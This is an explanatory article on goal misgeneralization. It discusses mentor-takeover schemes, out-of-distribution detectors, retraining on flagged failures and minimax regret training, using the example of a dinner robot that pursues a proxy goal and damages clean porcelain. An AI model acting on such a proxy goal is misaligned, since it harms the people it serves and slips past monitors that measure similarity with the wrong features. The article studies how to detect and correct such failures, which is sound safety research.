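At one step per second, 10¹⁸ steps would take about 32 billion years. These are worst-case limits for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and real agents might need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of data could help a lot.

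### Does an agent with a proxy goal know what is similar?

The algorithm needs to measure how far the current situation is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they call a major open problem. In their example, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, the assumption that similar spots carry similar risks could fail when similarity is measured by size alone. A better description of the spots would have to place them far apart.

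An agent with a proxy goal may have the wrong description for the same reason it has the wrong goal. Suppose the dinner robot measures distance with its own features, which are identical for clean and dirty plates. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero. But if loading a clean painted plate is harmful, the left-hand side is positive, so no value of L satisfies the inequality. Because the measured distance is zero, the robot treats the plate as familiar and doesn't ask.

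Measuring distance in pixels avoids a distance of zero, but L may then have to be large. If a clean and a dirty plate are 0.01 apart and loading the clean one raises the chance of lasting damage by 0.5, L must be at least 50, and the limit on regret grows in proportion to L. A new tablecloth also changes most of the picture, so the robot asks unnecessary questions. The theorem remains true, but the robot does not meet its conditions in any useful way.

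*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the agent's predicted reward, rather than a distance, to decide when a mentor should take over. In its model, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is now the size of the worst loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects little gain and a possible large loss from trying anything new. The mentor acts in its place whenever its predicted average future reward is −1 or lower. For example, if L is 99 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1 at every step, the mentor takes over once the agent estimates at least a 2 percent chance that its reward will immediately drop to −99 and stay there.

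The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, and learns to do about as well as the best mentor. The paper proves that any event a short enough program could recognise first happens while a mentor is in control, rather than the agent's own policy. If the mentors are safe, this protects against some harms that nobody foresaw.

But the proof concerns a version of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its experience and that no computer can run exactly. A trained network is much narrower. The coin agent's critic predicted reward even at an empty end wall, so a rule that calls the mentor when predicted reward is low would not have triggered there. It is also unclear whether "loads a clean cup" counts as a simple event for a program that receives only pixels.

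### Detecting a shift is easier than acting well after it

Some designers hope that an agent can correct itself after an alarm, without stopping or asking. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, tested this on a simulated walking robot whose controller uses camera images. The controller scored over 900 under mild changes in friction or damping, but its average score fell to about 26 when the robot's torso was made three or five times as heavy.

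A detector that used a separate vision network had an AUROC of at least 0.99. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, it caught more than 95 percent of shifted observations, including some with torso weights that Zhao had not used to calibrate it.

The corrections achieved much less. Zhao's best method trains a small extra network for each kind of shift, which adjusts the controller's actions only when the detector identifies that shift. This raised the scores by 5 to 8 points, so the robot still mostly failed. Retraining the whole controller lowered its normal score by 20 to 50 points, and applying a single correction in all conditions lowered it by about 410. For a robot with weakened motors, the extra network seemed to make things worse, as the score fell by an average of 17 points from 65.

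An anomaly score doesn't indicate which movement to change, in which direction or by how much. Zhao's detector also could not reliably distinguish between kinds of shift. Eight methods for separating known kinds of shift from new ones had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67.

These were capability failures. A wrong goal may be easier to correct in one respect, because the agent's skills still work. The coin agent can already run and jump, and brief help from an expert helped it get more coins. But the correction has to come from someone who knows the intended goal. Zhao's extra networks learned from scores in the changed environment, but a robot in a customer's home often gets no score.

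### Using alarms to retrain the agent

An alarm that comes too late for one customer can still protect the next if the robot is retrained on a recording of what happened. On ordinary evenings, a robot earns the same reward whether its goal is "wash dirty dishes" or "clear the table". A recording of the porcelain evening, labeled with the correct reward, separates the two goals because only a robot with the intended goal scores well on it. If an expert took over, the recording also contains the right action. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a system that requests demonstrations where the agent's action differs most from the expert's. The demonstrations this system collected were enough to train a new policy from scratch.

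Most flagged evenings don't distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Both robots get full marks when there are dirty dishes on a new tablecloth, so that recording can help the monitor avoid a false alarm but won't correct the goal. Someone has to sort the recordings before the company uses them, because if it added every flagged evening to the monitor's normal data, the monitor would learn to treat the porcelain as normal too.

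Even correctly labelled failures can have little effect on training if the training set is large. Suppose staff find five harmful evenings and add them to 100,000 ordinary ones. They would have to repeat each harmful evening about 200 times to make up 1 percent of the data, or about 2,200 times to make up 10 percent. Ordinary training needed those shares in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes. A robot that trains on the same five evenings thousands of times may memorise them.

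Minimax regret training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested in those mazes, deals with rarity more directly. An *adversary*, the part of the program that chooses training levels, searches for levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them. Regret here means the agent's shortfall from the best possible score. If an agent with a proxy goal loses 0.8 points in 1 percent of levels, its average loss in ordinary training is only 0.008, but the adversary makes it train on the levels where it loses the full 0.8.

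A short proof shows that this works in the ideal case. The policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy achieves the best possible score, and therefore zero regret, in every level. A policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε, whatever mix of levels the adversary chooses. The adversary could have chosen the mix found in deployment, so the regret there is also at most ε. The argument weakens if the policy can't observe what separates the levels. For example, no training method can teach a robot to leave only the clean plates alone if its camera can't distinguish them from dirty ones.

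In the experiments, one adversary stored levels with high estimated regret and replayed them. A more advanced adversary also made random edits to stored levels. The program estimated regret in two ways. The practical method subtracted the agent's current average score in a level from the highest score it had ever achieved there. The other calculated the best possible score with a maze-solving algorithm, which can rarely be done outside toy environments.

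With exact regret, the editing adversary prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games, even when only one underlying level in 100,000 separated the goals. With the practical estimate of regret, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The levels that separate the goals in that game contain few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high score by chance. The estimate of the best score was therefore too low, which made the regret look small, and the adversary did not select those levels.

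In the main experiments, edits could not turn an ordinary level into one where the goals conflict. When the researchers allowed such edits, the method could prevent the failure even if none of the original training levels contained a conflict. But someone has to provide edits that can produce the right kind of conflict, and the reward has to be correct in the new levels. An alarm can help with the first requirement. If staff rebuild the evening with the porcelain in a simulator, the adversary can vary the cups, the table and the lighting, and the robot can practise on thousands of versions instead of memorising one.
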